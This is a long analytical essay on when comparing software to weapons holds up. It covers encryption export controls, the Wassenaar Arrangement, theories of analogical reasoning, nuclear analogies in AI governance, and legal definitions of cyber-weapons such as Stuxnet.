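# Comparing Software to Weapons: When the Analogy Holds and How It Turns Technology Policy into a Moral Question

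## What it means to call software a weapon

People who argue about technology policy often compare software to weapons. Governments and companies have used the comparison to justify controlling certain code, while campaigners have used it to make such control look absurd. The comparison predates the current argument about artificial intelligence, and in the case of encryption it was much more than a figure of speech.

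The US State Department published its Munitions List, which covers goods that count as military for export, in the Federal Register of July 22, 1993. Firearms were in Category I, bombs in Category IV, and equipment for designing nuclear weapons in Category XVI. Category XIII included encryption programs, listed as software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information".

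The AI example comes from *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, a speech given on June 30, 2026. In it, CIA director John Ratcliffe (2026) said it would not be misplaced to call the capabilities of the most advanced AI models "akin to digital nuclear weapons".

### Three claims in one phrase

Both sentences link software to weapons, but they make different claims. The 1993 entry is a legal classification. It determined which government office an exporter had to ask for permission, and it applied whether or not anyone believed that a program could hurt people. Items on the list did not have to be weapons in the ordinary sense. Category XIII also covered military cameras, certain diving gear and camouflage paint, and Category X covered helmets.

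The entry for encryption software existed because such software was considered dangerous. When an engineer named Philip Karn wanted to export a disk of encryption source code, the text of a program as programmers write it, the State Department (1995) told him in a letter that the disk was a "defense article" because the software on it "can function to encrypt communications". It added that leaving such software uncontrolled would jeopardize national security. Whether the software encrypts is easy to check. The claim about national security is a forecast of what foreigners would do with the software, and someone could doubt it entirely while accepting the classification as a correct reading of the rules.

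Ratcliffe's remark is a warning about danger. Whether it is true depends on what the models can do, and it contains no rule about how to respond. In the same speech, he said the CIA could not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology and had to move fast. Others have linked the same comparison to different policies. Thanh Hà, in *Advanced AI is likened to digital nuclear weapons*, a Vietnamese news report, took Ratcliffe to be defending the Trump administration's controls on the release of top models. A few months later, a candidate for UN secretary-general called for international rules, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). These positions can coexist, since states that build nuclear weapons also try to stop others from getting them, but none of them follows from the warning alone.

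Calling software a weapon can also be a moral condemnation, meaning that whoever makes, sells or publishes it does wrong, much as an arms dealer does by supplying a murderer. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, came close to this when he likened selling advanced AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Because a condemnation judges people and what they do, it needs more support than a warning does. It requires some account of what the seller knew, what the buyer was likely to do, and whether the product's good uses count in the seller's favour.

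In practice, people confuse the three claims. A listener who learns that a program is legally a munition may suppose that it must be dangerous, and then that there is something disreputable about its author. Neither conclusion follows without further evidence. People make the opposite mistake when they show that a classification is silly and conclude that the danger must be imaginary.

### How the comparison works as an argument

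An argument by analogy reasons from a familiar thing, the source case, to a less familiar one, the target case. The definitions in *Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012) use the standard example that an electric circuit is like a plumbing system. The plumbing is the source case and the circuit is the target case. The mapping pairs the pump with the battery, the pipes with the wires, the flow of water with the electric current, and a narrow stretch of pipe with a resistor. A narrow pipe lets less water through, so the analogy leads to the correct conclusion that a resistor lets less current through.

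People who reason about electricity by comparing it to water carry over only some of what they know about water. They don't conclude that wires are wet, for example. But they can still carry over too much. Water pours out of a cut pipe, whereas current stops when a wire is cut. That difference is a disanalogy for anyone who wants to know what happens when the line breaks, but it doesn't matter to someone choosing a resistor.

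Analogies can both suggest ideas and justify conclusions, and the entry *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these roles as hard to separate completely. The overlap does little harm in the circuit example, because anyone who doubts the conclusion can measure the current. Comparisons between software and weapons, however, usually end in a rule rather than a prediction. Suppose a rifle is the source case and an encryption program is the target case, with the gunmaker mapped onto the programmer and the foreign buyer onto the foreign user. An exporter of rifles needs a licence, and if that rule is carried over by analogy, an exporter of the program should need one too. Measurement can't settle whether somebody ought to need a licence, so much more depends on whether the comparison is a good one, which requires separate tests.

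The comparison's meaning also depends on which weapon the speaker has in mind. An American may own a rifle but not a nuclear bomb. "Regulate it like a weapon" could mean a licence, a registry, a ban or a state monopoly, so two people can agree on the slogan while wanting opposite policies.

### The software in question

Encryption scrambles data so that only the intended reader can understand it. *Encryption Export Controls*, a 2001 Congressional Research Service report for the US Congress, explains that modern encryption generally combines an algorithm, a fixed procedure for scrambling, with a key, a string of digits that people choose or generate for their own use. Related techniques can confirm who sent a message and show that nobody altered it on the way. The 1993 Munitions List covered products that could keep data secret but exempted those limited to that kind of checking.

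An exploit is code, or sometimes a carefully built message or file, that uses a flaw in a program to make a computer do something its owner did not allow. A thief may use one to get into a bank's network, and the bank's own security staff may use the same one beforehand to prove that the flaw is real and needs fixing.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer sets them through training, a long and expensive computation over large amounts of data. The result is a file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run or alter the model. Many companies keep their weights on their own servers and let customers send requests, so they can refuse a request or close an account. Other developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. After that, the developer has no practical way to recall the copies, and users can retrain the model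 to remove its built-in limits.

A comparison with weapons may fit one kind of software and not another, because different kinds do different things. Encryption mostly protects information, while an exploit gets past protection. A general AI model can help with either job and with thousands of others, from translation to tax returns.

### Munitions, dual-use goods and the Wassenaar Arrangement

An export control is a legal requirement to get permission before sending goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. It can also apply inside the country. The Congressional Research Service notes that US rules treated disclosing encryption software to a foreigner as an export, so a researcher could in principle break the law by discussing the subject at a US conference.

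The United States keeps two main export control lists. The State Department runs the Munitions List under the Arms Export Control Act. In the text reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, the test for future additions is whether an item gives "a critical military or intelligence advantage" that warrants control. The Commerce Department runs the Commerce Control List, which mostly covers dual-use goods. *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, a page from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, defines these as items with civil applications as well as military, terrorist or mass-destruction ones. Commerce also has authority over purely civilian items and some exclusively military ones that do not warrant stricter treatment. The University of South Alabama's *Examples of dual-use items* gives the Commerce list's ten broad categories, which include nuclear materials, lasers,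 computers, and a category that combines telecommunications with information security.

The choice of list matters to exporters. According to the Congressional Research Service, arms exporters must register with the State Department and obtain licences, and they face severe penalties if they don't. They cannot ask a court to review the decision that their product is a defense article. The arms export law also doesn't require officials to consider whether foreign customers can already get the same product elsewhere. The Commerce Department requires licences for some items but lets companies export many others under standing exceptions.

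The US government once classified commercial encryption as a munition, then stopped. The 1993 Munitions List covered cameras only if someone had designed or modified them for military purposes. It covered encryption based on capability alone, with exemptions for such things as cash machines and pay television, which helps explain how an ordinary office program could be listed. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department. The current Munitions List, as published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, covers cryptographic systems only if they are "military or intelligence" systems. A program could therefore stop being a munition without any change to its code, which is a reason to be careful about treating the old classification as evidence of what encryption is.

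Other governments face the same choices, and many coordinate them through the Wassenaar Arrangement. It succeeded CoCom, the committee that coordinated export restrictions during the Cold War. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* dates the founding declaration to December 1995, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023) dates the arrangement itself to 1996 and counts 42 members. Members agree on a list of munitions and a list of dual-use goods, and report to one another on certain sales and refusals.

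The Wassenaar Arrangement is voluntary. BIS's *Multilateral Export Control Regimes* explains that member governments apply the controls themselves, so a new entry on a Wassenaar list doesn't bind companies until a government adds it to its own rules. The stated purpose is fairly modest. Members aim to make transfers of arms and related goods more open and responsible and to prevent "destabilizing accumulations" of them. Wassenaar does not ban the items on its lists. Separate groups deal with nuclear weapons, with chemical and biological weapons, and with missiles, so anyone who wants arms-control rules for software has several existing models to choose from. Encryption falls under Wassenaar, a licensing system for conventional arms and dual-use goods.

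Outside export law, people often use "dual-use" for anything that can do both good and harm. This wider sense overlaps with the export-law sense, which covers, for example, an encryption program that serves both a hospital and an army. An exploit that could be used by either a bank's security staff or a bank robber is dual-use in the wider sense, even if no military uses it. Almost any useful tool is dual-use in this sense, so the label alone is a weak argument for putting something on a control list.

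### The moral charge and the rival comparisons

Moralisation is the process of coming to judge something as right or wrong after treating it as a matter of preference or practicality. People who think a product is wrong, and not just impractical, usually want others to stop making it, in addition to doing without it themselves.

Comparing software to weapons raises more than a technical question for export lawyers, because weapons already carry strong moral associations. An official may only want to borrow a licensing procedure, but the audience may also think of arms dealers and bombs. When does the comparison support the rule that people draw from it? And what happens to a policy debate when the moral associations carry over, whether or not the rule fits?

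People who reject the comparison between software and weapons nearly always use another analogy instead. Some defenders of encryption have called it mathematics, which nobody needs a licence to publish. Some have called it a lock, and shops sell good locks to everyone even though burglars can use them too. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that analysts have compared AI to electricity and industrialisation, and argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting policy. A person who thinks of AI as electricity will tend to think about safety standards and wide access, and hardly at all about keeping the technology from spreading.

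The comparison with speech has had the most direct legal effect. If source code is speech, then requiring a licence looks like making authors get the government's permission before they publish, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution rarely allows. The Congressional Research Service found that American courts had split on this, generally depending on whether they saw encryption code as expressive or functional. Karn had made the speech argument too. The State Department answered that the files on the disk, although text, could "with little effort" be turned into a working program. Both descriptions were accurate, because a programmer could read the disk to learn how a cipher works, and a computer could, after one routine step, use it to encrypt a file.

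## How to tell a sound analogy from a misleading one

Karn's disk resembled both a book and a piece of equipment, and each resemblance pointed to a different legal rule, so resemblance alone can't settle which rule applies. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have each tried to work out what else is needed, and their answers overlap enough to give some usable tests.

### Which likenesses count

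The philosopher Mary Hesse set out analogies in two columns, one for the source case and one for the target case. Her simplest example, which Paul Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces, is for somebody wondering whether people live on the moon:

| Earth | Moon | Hesse's term |
|---|---|---|
| spherical | spherical | positive analogy |
| has an atmosphere | has none | negative analogy |
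| has humans | unknown | neutral analogy |

The positive analogy consists of the known similarities between the two cases, and the negative analogy consists of the known differences. The neutral analogy consists of features that are true of the source case but still uncertain in the target case, so any conclusion worth arguing for has to start as one of these features.

Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an analogy, because many similarities have nothing to do with the conclusion. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid listed what the other planets share with Earth: they orbit the sun, they turn on an axis, and several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think that living things inhabit them. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, an encyclopedia entry that Bartha also wrote, uses an absurd case to show that a similarity can be irrelevant. Among swans, "has the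 same colour as" obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as" does among lines. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect lines of one length to do so.

Hesse dealt with this by looking at how the features within each column are related, as well as comparing the columns. She thought that in a good analogy, a causal link connects the similarities to the feature being inferred, and the target case doesn't lack anything essential to that link. People need air, so the moon's lack of an atmosphere outweighs its earthlike shape and any number of other similarities. Her conditions are a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve respects in which lightning agreed with the electricity in his laboratory, including the colour of the light and the sulphurous smell. He guessed that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, as they attracted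 laboratory electricity, and wrote, "Let the experiment be made." He knew of no causal link between the twelve similarities and this attraction, but his argument was still good, and he was right to propose testing it.

The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in *Structure-Mapping* (1983) that analogies carry over relations between things and mostly leave behind the attributes of single things. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something. Whether they share a shape or size doesn't affect the analogy. Some relations also matter more than others. When people compare an atom to the solar system, they carry over the fact that the sun is more massive than the planets, because it belongs with other facts about attraction and orbits. They leave out the fact that the sun is hotter than the planets, because it doesn't help explain the orbits. Gentner distinguishes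 analogies from comparisons that share attributes but no relations, as when a sunflower looks like the sun. A program with a menacing name and military customers may resemble a missile in about that way.

A close structural match can still mislead. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* argues against Gentner's theory with the example of inferring possible life on Mars from microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes. Present-day Mars matches Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago does, but the ancient planet is more likely to have had life because cold makes life harder. To judge an analogy, one has to know whether a shared feature counts for or against the conclusion.

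Bartha's own test requires a clear connection, within the source case, between the known similarities and the feature that the argument carries over. It also requires a reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target case. He illustrates this with geometry. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. Someone might guess, correctly, that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. Writing out the proof for rectangles, noting what it relies on, and checking whether any of that lacks a counterpart in three dimensions helps more than listing the ways boxes differ from rectangles. For rifles and software, the test starts by asking why the law requires a licence to export rifles. Until somebody answers that, nobody can tell which differences between a rifle and a program matter.

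The first comparison that comes to mind also warrants caution, because it may rest on surface likeness. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes an experiment in which people had to argue persuasively about a made-up situation and could draw on popular films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70% used the film when the situation resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when the likeness lay mainly in the underlying relations. Experts are better at recalling comparisons based on deeper likeness within their own field. Surface and deeper likeness often go together in ordinary life, so the obvious comparison may still be a good one, but the ease with which it comes to mind is weak evidence of that.

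### Analogies in law, and whether to do without them

Lawyers have the most practice at drawing rules from analogies. *Analogical Reasoning* (Sunstein, 2021) divides the process into five steps: a lawyer notes the features of an earlier case, sees that a new case shares some of them, notes how the law treated the earlier case, finds a principle that explains that treatment, and applies the principle to the new case. Sunstein considers finding the principle the hardest step.

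In *Bad Beginnings*, the legal scholar Larry Alexander repeats one of Sunstein's examples. A statute bans dogs from restaurants but makes an exception for guide dogs, and a police officer brings a drug-sniffing dog into an airport restaurant. If the exception exists because blind people couldn't otherwise eat out, the officer has a weak claim to it. If it exists because trained working dogs behave well, the officer has a strong one. The drug-sniffing dog is equally similar to a guide dog in both cases, so the strength of the analogy depends on the reason for the exception.

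Scott Brewer (1996), in *Exemplary Reasoning*, distinguishes the rule that links the shared features to the conclusion from the rationale that explains and justifies the rule. Sunstein's principle combines the two. Brewer also shows how a judge can resist an analogy. In the American case of Mills v. Wyman, a father promised to repay a stranger who had looked after his gravely ill son, then broke his promise. Earlier judges had written that a moral obligation was enough to make such a promise binding. Chief Judge Parker agreed that the father had a moral obligation, but he noticed that the earlier cases all involved an obligation that had once been legally valid and that the law had later extinguished, for example through bankruptcy. The father had never had such an obligation, so the court refused to enforce his promise. Parker had added a condition to the rule, and the narrower rule would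 apply to other people's promises as well. Anyone who distinguishes two cases similarly commits to applying the same distinction to other cases.

Alexander thinks that this form of reasoning is "a fantasy". He accepts that courts can follow rules laid down by earlier courts, but he denies that likeness adds a method of its own. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour, for example, makes two drivers doing 65 "alike" and a third doing 50 different, whatever cars they drive. The philosopher John Norton takes a related view of science. He thinks that facts about the particular system support each inference, and that no general logic of analogy does. On this view, someone deciding about an encryption program should set aside the comparison with rifles and find out who would use the program, what harm they could do with it, and whether a licence would prevent any of that harm.

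But officials mostly work with existing rules, and new things keep appearing that the people who wrote the rules never considered. Alexander himself recounts McBoyle v. United States, in which the Supreme Court had to apply a law against taking stolen motor vehicles across state lines. The law listed cars, trucks and motorcycles, followed by "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". McBoyle had moved a stolen aeroplane, which fits those words, but the Court held that the law didn't cover it. More facts about the aeroplane would not have helped, because the Court had to decide whether it belonged with cars.

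Frederick Schauer, whose earlier work Alexander cites as an attack on legal analogy, has since defended a version of this reply. In *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, Schauer and Spellman (2017) argue that analogical reasoning starts with noticing a similarity, and that what people notice depends on their knowledge and training. A Harvard teaching text, *Legal Reasoning*, adds that comparing a new case with old ones helps a lawyer keep in mind several purposes of a rule, some of which the lawyer would miss by working from a single stated purpose.

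These replies seem right about classification. People can't look at every particular of a new program, and a familiar case helps them decide where to look first. But once the comparison suggests a rule, people have to use the facts about the program and the reasons behind the rule to decide whether it should apply, which is most of what the sceptics wanted.

### Forecasts and demands for consistency

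Some comparisons with weapons are forecasts, such as the claim that AI will spread from country to country as nuclear weapons did. Others are demands for consistency, such as the argument that the government should license encryption exports because it licenses rifle exports. People often confuse the two kinds, although it takes different objections to defeat each.

The best-studied forecasts by analogy come from war. Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) describes a White House meeting on July 21, 1965, about whether to commit 100,000 American troops to South Vietnam. George Ball argued against it. Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to South Vietnam, answered that staying out carried a greater risk of a third world war, and asked, "Can't we see the similarity to our own indolence at Munich?" Munich was the 1938 agreement in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia.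 Khong writes such arguments as AX:BX::AY:BY, where the reasoner takes the first three terms as known and infers the fourth. In Lodge's argument, Munich (A) was a case of Western indolence (X) and led to world war (Y). Staying out of Vietnam (B) would also be indolence (X), so it would also lead to world war (Y).

To rebut a forecast like Lodge's, a critic has to find a difference in the causes. If giving way at Munich led to war because Hitler commanded a great power and meant to conquer Europe, then the forecast depends on whether anyone in 1965 was in a similar position. Lodge's word "indolence" describes only the Western side. Pointing out that the United States had different treaty obligations in Asia would not answer Lodge, though it would matter a great deal to someone who said that America *owed* Vietnam what it had owed others.

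Khong draws on interviews with senior officials and declassified documents to argue that leaders use analogies to process information and choose between options, not only to justify their choices afterwards. He concludes that three analogies (Korea, Munich and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu) can account for the American choices in Vietnam. He also uses psychology to explain why policymakers often use analogies badly. But policymakers sometimes use them well. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy worried about repeating the mistakes of 1914 and didn't want an American air strike to look like Pearl Harbor in reverse. He chose a naval blockade, which worked.

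The Pearl Harbor comparison was partly about consistency, since Americans had condemned a surprise air attack and would now have been making one. A demand for consistency fails when our reasons for treating one case as we do don't apply to the other. A well-trained pet might cause as little trouble in a restaurant as a guide dog, so any forecast about one would hold for the other, but the blind diner's need would still justify letting in only the guide dog. Causal differences, however, may not matter. Poison gas and explosives work in different ways, but a government can have the same reason to control both.

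Demands for consistency are also weak because a government that treats two similar things differently can become consistent by licensing both or neither. Anyone who wants both licensed needs a separate argument that the rule is a good one where it already applies. That argument will usually depend on a forecast that licensing will keep the goods away from somebody, because requiring a licence is only worthwhile if it does.

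### What scholars have borrowed from nuclear history

AI has been compared to things as different as nuclear fission, the human brain, climate change, the discovery of fire and a first meeting with aliens, according to a 2023 survey by Matthijs Maas that Sophia Hatz cites in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). Hatz studies only the nuclear comparison. She searched two large databases of academic work, preprints and the open web, in English, for terms such as "nonproliferation" together with "artificial intelligence", and then followed up the reference lists. She included the 43 works she found that were mainly about AI risks or governance, drew explicitly on nuclear technology or its history, engaged properly with a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations.

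She sorts them into four problem areas. Some scholars study the early years of a transformative technology. Toby Ord, for example, noted that Soviet spies had got past the Manhattan Project's security. He concluded that AI developers could not count on secrecy to give them time for safety work. Others study rivalry between states and borrow ideas such as deterrence. A third group studies international institutions and treaties, usually with the International Atomic Energy Agency as the model, and most of these analyses focus on how poorly it would fit AI. The last area is domestic safety regulation, where AI is often compared to a nuclear power station, with its safety inspections and insurance rules. An author who wants AI companies to show in advance that their risks stay below a set limit is making a nuclear comparison, but hardly one with weapons.

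Critics of the nuclear comparison point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, used across the economy, that it is digital and hard to detect, that private companies develop it, and that people disagree about its dangers. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison is useful even without a close likeness. It supplies concepts, as when Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states hold back from seeking AI dominance because each could sabotage the other's attempt. It also supplies cautionary lessons, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy that the Soviet Union rejected as a way to cement American dominance. Finally, it widens the range of options, because proposals to put AI under an international monopoly are easier to discuss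 when serious people once proposed the same for atomic energy.

The defence works best when a precedent is used to suggest options. Philosophers distinguish between showing that an idea is probable and showing that it deserves serious consideration, and a precedent can do the second even when the two cases have little in common. Borrowing concepts requires more similarity than it seems to. Anyone can use the vocabulary of deterrence, but the claim that threats of sabotage would restrain AI rivals is a forecast, and it holds only if each side can find and damage what the other is building. The lesson of the Baruch Plan likewise assumes that a country behind in AI would react to a lopsided offer as the Soviet Union did, which is plausible but is still a claim of similarity. Hatz accepts that these uses benefit from some similarity. The only use that depends on difference is finding out that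 a nuclear policy would fail for AI, for instance because inspectors can track uranium more easily than software.

Her review covered only works that drew on nuclear history and made recommendations, so it probably left out scholars who studied that history and found nothing to borrow. The 43 works are therefore good evidence of what careful authors can do with the comparison, but not of how often it misleads people.

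Careful authors say what they are borrowing from an analogy. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI with nuclear technology, the Industrial Revolution and earlier computing, and uses each comparison for a different purpose. The nuclear comparison concerns consequences rather than physics and supports safety rules, while the industrial one supports spending on skills and infrastructure. Public remarks can be too short for that kind of explanation, as when Ratcliffe called AI models "akin to digital nuclear weapons" in half a sentence. A listener could have taken the phrase as a borrowed concept, a warning from history or a call to copy the nuclear rules. A Vietnamese news report linked it to release controls, a link Ratcliffe had not made.

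Hatz's defence partly applies here. People can reasonably use a bare comparison to say that the possible harm is large enough to deserve attention, because that requires only a likeness in scale. But a bare comparison can't support any particular rule. Some public speakers do say what they are using the comparison for. The candidate for UN secretary-general who wanted rules akin to those for nuclear weapons was offering a template that critics could test. Context sometimes makes the use clear too, as at the 1965 meeting, where everyone knew that Lodge wanted to send troops. But Lodge still didn't explain why Munich had led to war or whether Vietnam would too, which was the step that most needed checking.

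### Questions to ask of a comparison with weapons

Most of the tests above come down to a few questions, which work for a speech as well as for a statute.

1. Which weapon does the speaker mean, and which act involving the software? Selling, publishing and using a program are different acts.
2. What conclusion does the speaker draw, and is it a forecast or a demand for consistency?
3. Why does that conclusion hold for the weapon?
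4. Does the same reason hold for the software?
5. Does some other familiar thing fit that reason better than the weapon does?
6. If a critic points to a difference, what else would that difference exempt?

### Rifles and encryption

One analogy is that publishing an encryption program is like shipping rifles abroad. Suppose a programmer puts the source code online for anyone to copy for free, and an official wants to require an export licence for it, as for rifles.

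| Feature | Shipping rifles | Publishing the program |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets it | A buyer whom the seller can name | Anyone who finds it |
| Cost of one more | The price of a rifle | Almost nothing |
| What it does | Wounds and kills | Hides the content of messages and files |
| Use to an army | Soldiers fight with it | Soldiers talk without the enemy listening in |
| Other uses | Hunting, sport, self-defence | Banking, medical records, private letters |
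| What it teaches | Little about how to make rifles | How the cipher works |
| Checks on the way out | Customs officers can open the crate | Nobody carries anything across a border |

Whether the differences matter depends on why rifles need a licence. One possible reason is to keep the means of killing away from people who would misuse them. That reason barely applies to the program, if at all, because the program wounds nobody. Another is to avoid strengthening foreign forces that might become enemies. That reason does cover the program, because an army benefits when its opponents can no longer read its messages, and it is close to the reason the State Department gave Karn. But someone can make that argument without comparing the program to a rifle. The 1993 Munitions List also covered helmets, which protect the wearer and hurt nobody. Helmets are a much closer match for encryption, so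 comparing the publication of an encryption program to shipping helmets abroad would have been fairer and less frightening.

It is reasonable to predict that the program will reach people the government distrusts, even more so than with rifles, because the programmer can't turn anyone away. But the prediction that a licence would prevent this does not hold. Licensing works for rifles because an official can investigate a named buyer before the rifles ship, and because each rifle stopped means one fewer in the wrong hands. A published program has no named buyer, and a single copy abroad can supply everyone there. The official could forbid publication altogether, but that is a different and more restrictive rule, and rifle exports provide no precedent for it.

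Supporters of control can answer part of this by pointing out that most people use the software that came with their computer. Requiring the big software companies to get a licence might therefore keep many foreign messages readable even after the code was public. This is a fair argument about selling products. A sale to a foreign ministry also gives the official a buyer to investigate, so the rule for rifles fits fairly well. The same code can therefore pass the test when a company sells it and fail when a programmer publishes it.

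An arms dealer who supplies a warlord has chosen a customer and can foresee what the customer will do, while a programmer who releases an encryption program to the public hasn't chosen who will use it. That difference doesn't by itself clear the programmer of blame, because a man who left crates of rifles in the street wouldn't have chosen who took them either, and he would still be reckless. A better defence is that the program doesn't injure anyone directly and that banks, patients and letter-writers benefit greatly from it. This defence depends on who uses encryption and for what, so it could be weaker for another kind of program.

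The remaining argument is that a government that licenses rifles should, for consistency, license encryption software too. Critics may reply that a program is only information, and that information should be free to travel. Like Judge Parker's rule, this one reaches beyond the case at hand, because it would also exempt the blueprints for a rifle or a bomb. Some critics will accept that result, but the others need a different distinction. A promising one is that people use encryption mainly for civilian purposes. Under that rule, a bank's encryption program would need no arms licence, while a cipher built for tank radios still would.

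## What counts as a weapon when the thing is code

A rule that requires a licence for a tank radio's cipher but not for a bank's cipher classifies programs by what their makers intended them for. Lawyers also classify things by what they can do and by how people use them. These three approaches often give different results for software but rarely for rifles, because gunmakers build military rifles to wound, the rifles can wound, and soldiers use them to wound.

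### Made to harm, able to harm, used to harm

Rid and McBurney (2012) argued in *Cyber-Weapons* that ready-made hacking tools mostly cause embarrassment and that destructive attacks need complex, custom-built ones. Their definition of a cyber-weapon depends on the aim behind the code. In the wording used by the National Security Archive, a research library at George Washington University, code is a cyber-weapon if somebody uses it, or designed it, "with the aim of threatening or causing" harm to buildings, computer systems or living beings, whether that harm is physical, functional or mental.

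This definition covers a program that locks a hospital's records until somebody pays a ransom, even if the part that does the locking is ordinary encryption. It leaves out accidents, such as the program Robert Morris released in 1988, which spread across the early internet. Lin recounts in *Governance of Information Technology and Cyber Weapons* that Morris meant it to copy itself onto each machine once, but an error made it do so many times. It reached about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of those then online, and crashed them. Morris had not aimed at harm, so his program wasn't a cyber-weapon under this definition. A spy's program that only copies files also seems to fall outside it, though Lin would include it because he counts exposing secrets as one of the effects that make something a cyber weapon.

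The Tallinn Manual is a non-binding guide, written by a group of legal experts, to how international law applies to cyber operations. Biller and Schmitt (2019), in *Classification of Cyber Capabilities and Operations as Weapons, Means, or Methods*, quote its second edition, which defines cyber weapons as those "used, designed, or intended to be used" to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. Any one of the three conditions is enough, so an ordinary maintenance program becomes a weapon when a soldier uses it to wreck a pump. *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, from the NATO-affiliated research centre CCDCOE, quotes a narrower definition by Gary Brown and Andrew Metcalf, who require harm to be the "primary purpose" for which the object was designed. The maintenance program would not be a weapon under that definition.

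The Tallinn test requires more serious harm than Rid and McBurney do. The experts agreed that a system is damaged if it stops working permanently or needs repair, but they didn't agree about milder effects. An attack that takes a website offline for an afternoon may therefore involve no weapon under the Tallinn test, even though it causes functional harm.

Some definitions of a weapon rely on capability. Under a manual on air and missile warfare, which Biller and Schmitt also quote, the test is whether a thing used in combat is "capable of causing" injury or damage. The limit to combat matters because capability alone would cover kitchen knives, lorries and much of the software that runs factories. Export officials still like capability tests. An inspector can check what a program does much more easily than what its author wanted. In the UK, officials classify goods purely by technical specification,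 whatever the buyer intends, according to the University of Manchester's *Who decides what is classed as dual use*.

Schmitt edited the Tallinn Manual, but he and Biller reject its view that code can be a weapon. They find that clubs, bullets, poison, radiation and germs all cause injury or damage directly, with no other device or action needed in between. Design matters too, so a small club made for hitting people is a weapon, but a rock that a soldier picks up in a fight isn't. They argue that code doesn't cause damage directly, because it is a set of instructions and the target computer does the damage by following them. They compare code to a message from an air traffic controller telling a pilot that the plane is at 2,000 feet when it is at 500. The controller would be responsible for a crash, but nobody would call the message a weapon.

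### Stuxnet

The hardest example for this argument is Stuxnet, a self-spreading program, or worm, that attacked Iran's nuclear programme in 2009 and 2010. It made uranium-enriching centrifuges at a plant in Natanz spin too fast. Lin says it destroyed about 1,000 of them and that the United States, possibly with Israel, is widely believed to have been responsible. Stuxnet is a weapon by Rid and McBurney's definition and by the Tallinn test. Biller and Schmitt say it wasn't one, because the plant's own control system did the damage. They call such operations a method of warfare. The laws of war also cover methods that need no weapon, such as starving an enemy.

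The comparison with the air traffic controller doesn't fit Stuxnet very well, because sending instructions to the control system at Natanz was more like lighting a fuse than deceiving a pilot. A pilot can doubt a false message and decide not to act on it, but the control system could only carry out its instructions.

Biller and Schmitt also have practical reasons for their view. A 1977 treaty requires its members to check whether each new weapon is lawful, which would be hard to do for the code that military hackers sometimes write in the middle of an operation. Another rule forbids moving munitions across a neutral country, which would be hard to apply to data passing through that country's cables. These are reasonable grounds for exempting code from those two rules, but they have little bearing on whether an exporter should need a licence or how much Stuxnet's makers were to blame for the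 damage.

Stuxnet also behaved differently from a bomb. The Register's *The cyber-weapons paradox* (2012) reports Rid's argument that the more harm code can do, the fewer targets it can harm. A more powerful bomb destroys more of what is nearby, but destructive code has to fit its target so closely that it does little anywhere else. Stuxnet spread to more than 100,000 Windows computers without damaging them. Rid thought that anything more advanced would need a state's resources. Lin adds that attackers need detailed knowledge of the target and sometimes a replica to practise on, which Stuxnet's makers had at Israel's Dimona nuclear complex. Unlike a rifle, the code may also work only once, because using it can reveal the flaw it depends on, which the victim can then repair.

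### The two senses of "dual-use"

People who defend a program against the weapon label often say that it also has good uses, or that it is "dual-use". That term can contrast civilian uses with military ones or, more broadly, benign uses with malign ones. *Limits of Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, dates the broader sense to the years after 2001, when Australian researchers accidentally created a mousepox virus that was always lethal.

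Whether a technology has military uses is a separate question from whether it has malign ones. An extremely lethal virus has obvious malign uses, but it makes a poor military weapon because an army can't control it after release, though a doomsday cult might not care about that. An army that encrypts its soldiers' medical records is using software for a military purpose, but few people would call that use malign. Knowing that a product is dual-use under the export rules therefore doesn't help an exporter judge whether selling it is wrong.

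Having good uses doesn't settle much about whether something is a weapon in either sense. People hunt with rifles, and uranium fuels power stations, yet governments control both. The case for a control depends on how much good it would prevent and whether a rule can separate the good uses from the bad. For uranium it often can, because most power stations run on lightly enriched uranium while bombs need it highly enriched, so inspectors can allow one and forbid the other. Exploits have no such dividing line, because a security tester and a thief can use the same one.

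Since people can misuse almost any useful tool, Forge (2009), in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, suggests asking whether people actually have the capacity and willingness to misuse a particular tool. That is a better question to ask an official than whether misuse is conceivable, though it is often harder to answer.

### Features that bear on control

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Concluding Observations*, from a study of dual-use technologies, ranks nuclear technology as the easiest to govern and information technology as the hardest, with biology in between. It attributes the ranking to each technology's history and uses, the materials and equipment involved, the effort needed to do harm, and the possible effects. Six features matter most when comparing code with weapons, and they are relevant to different rules.

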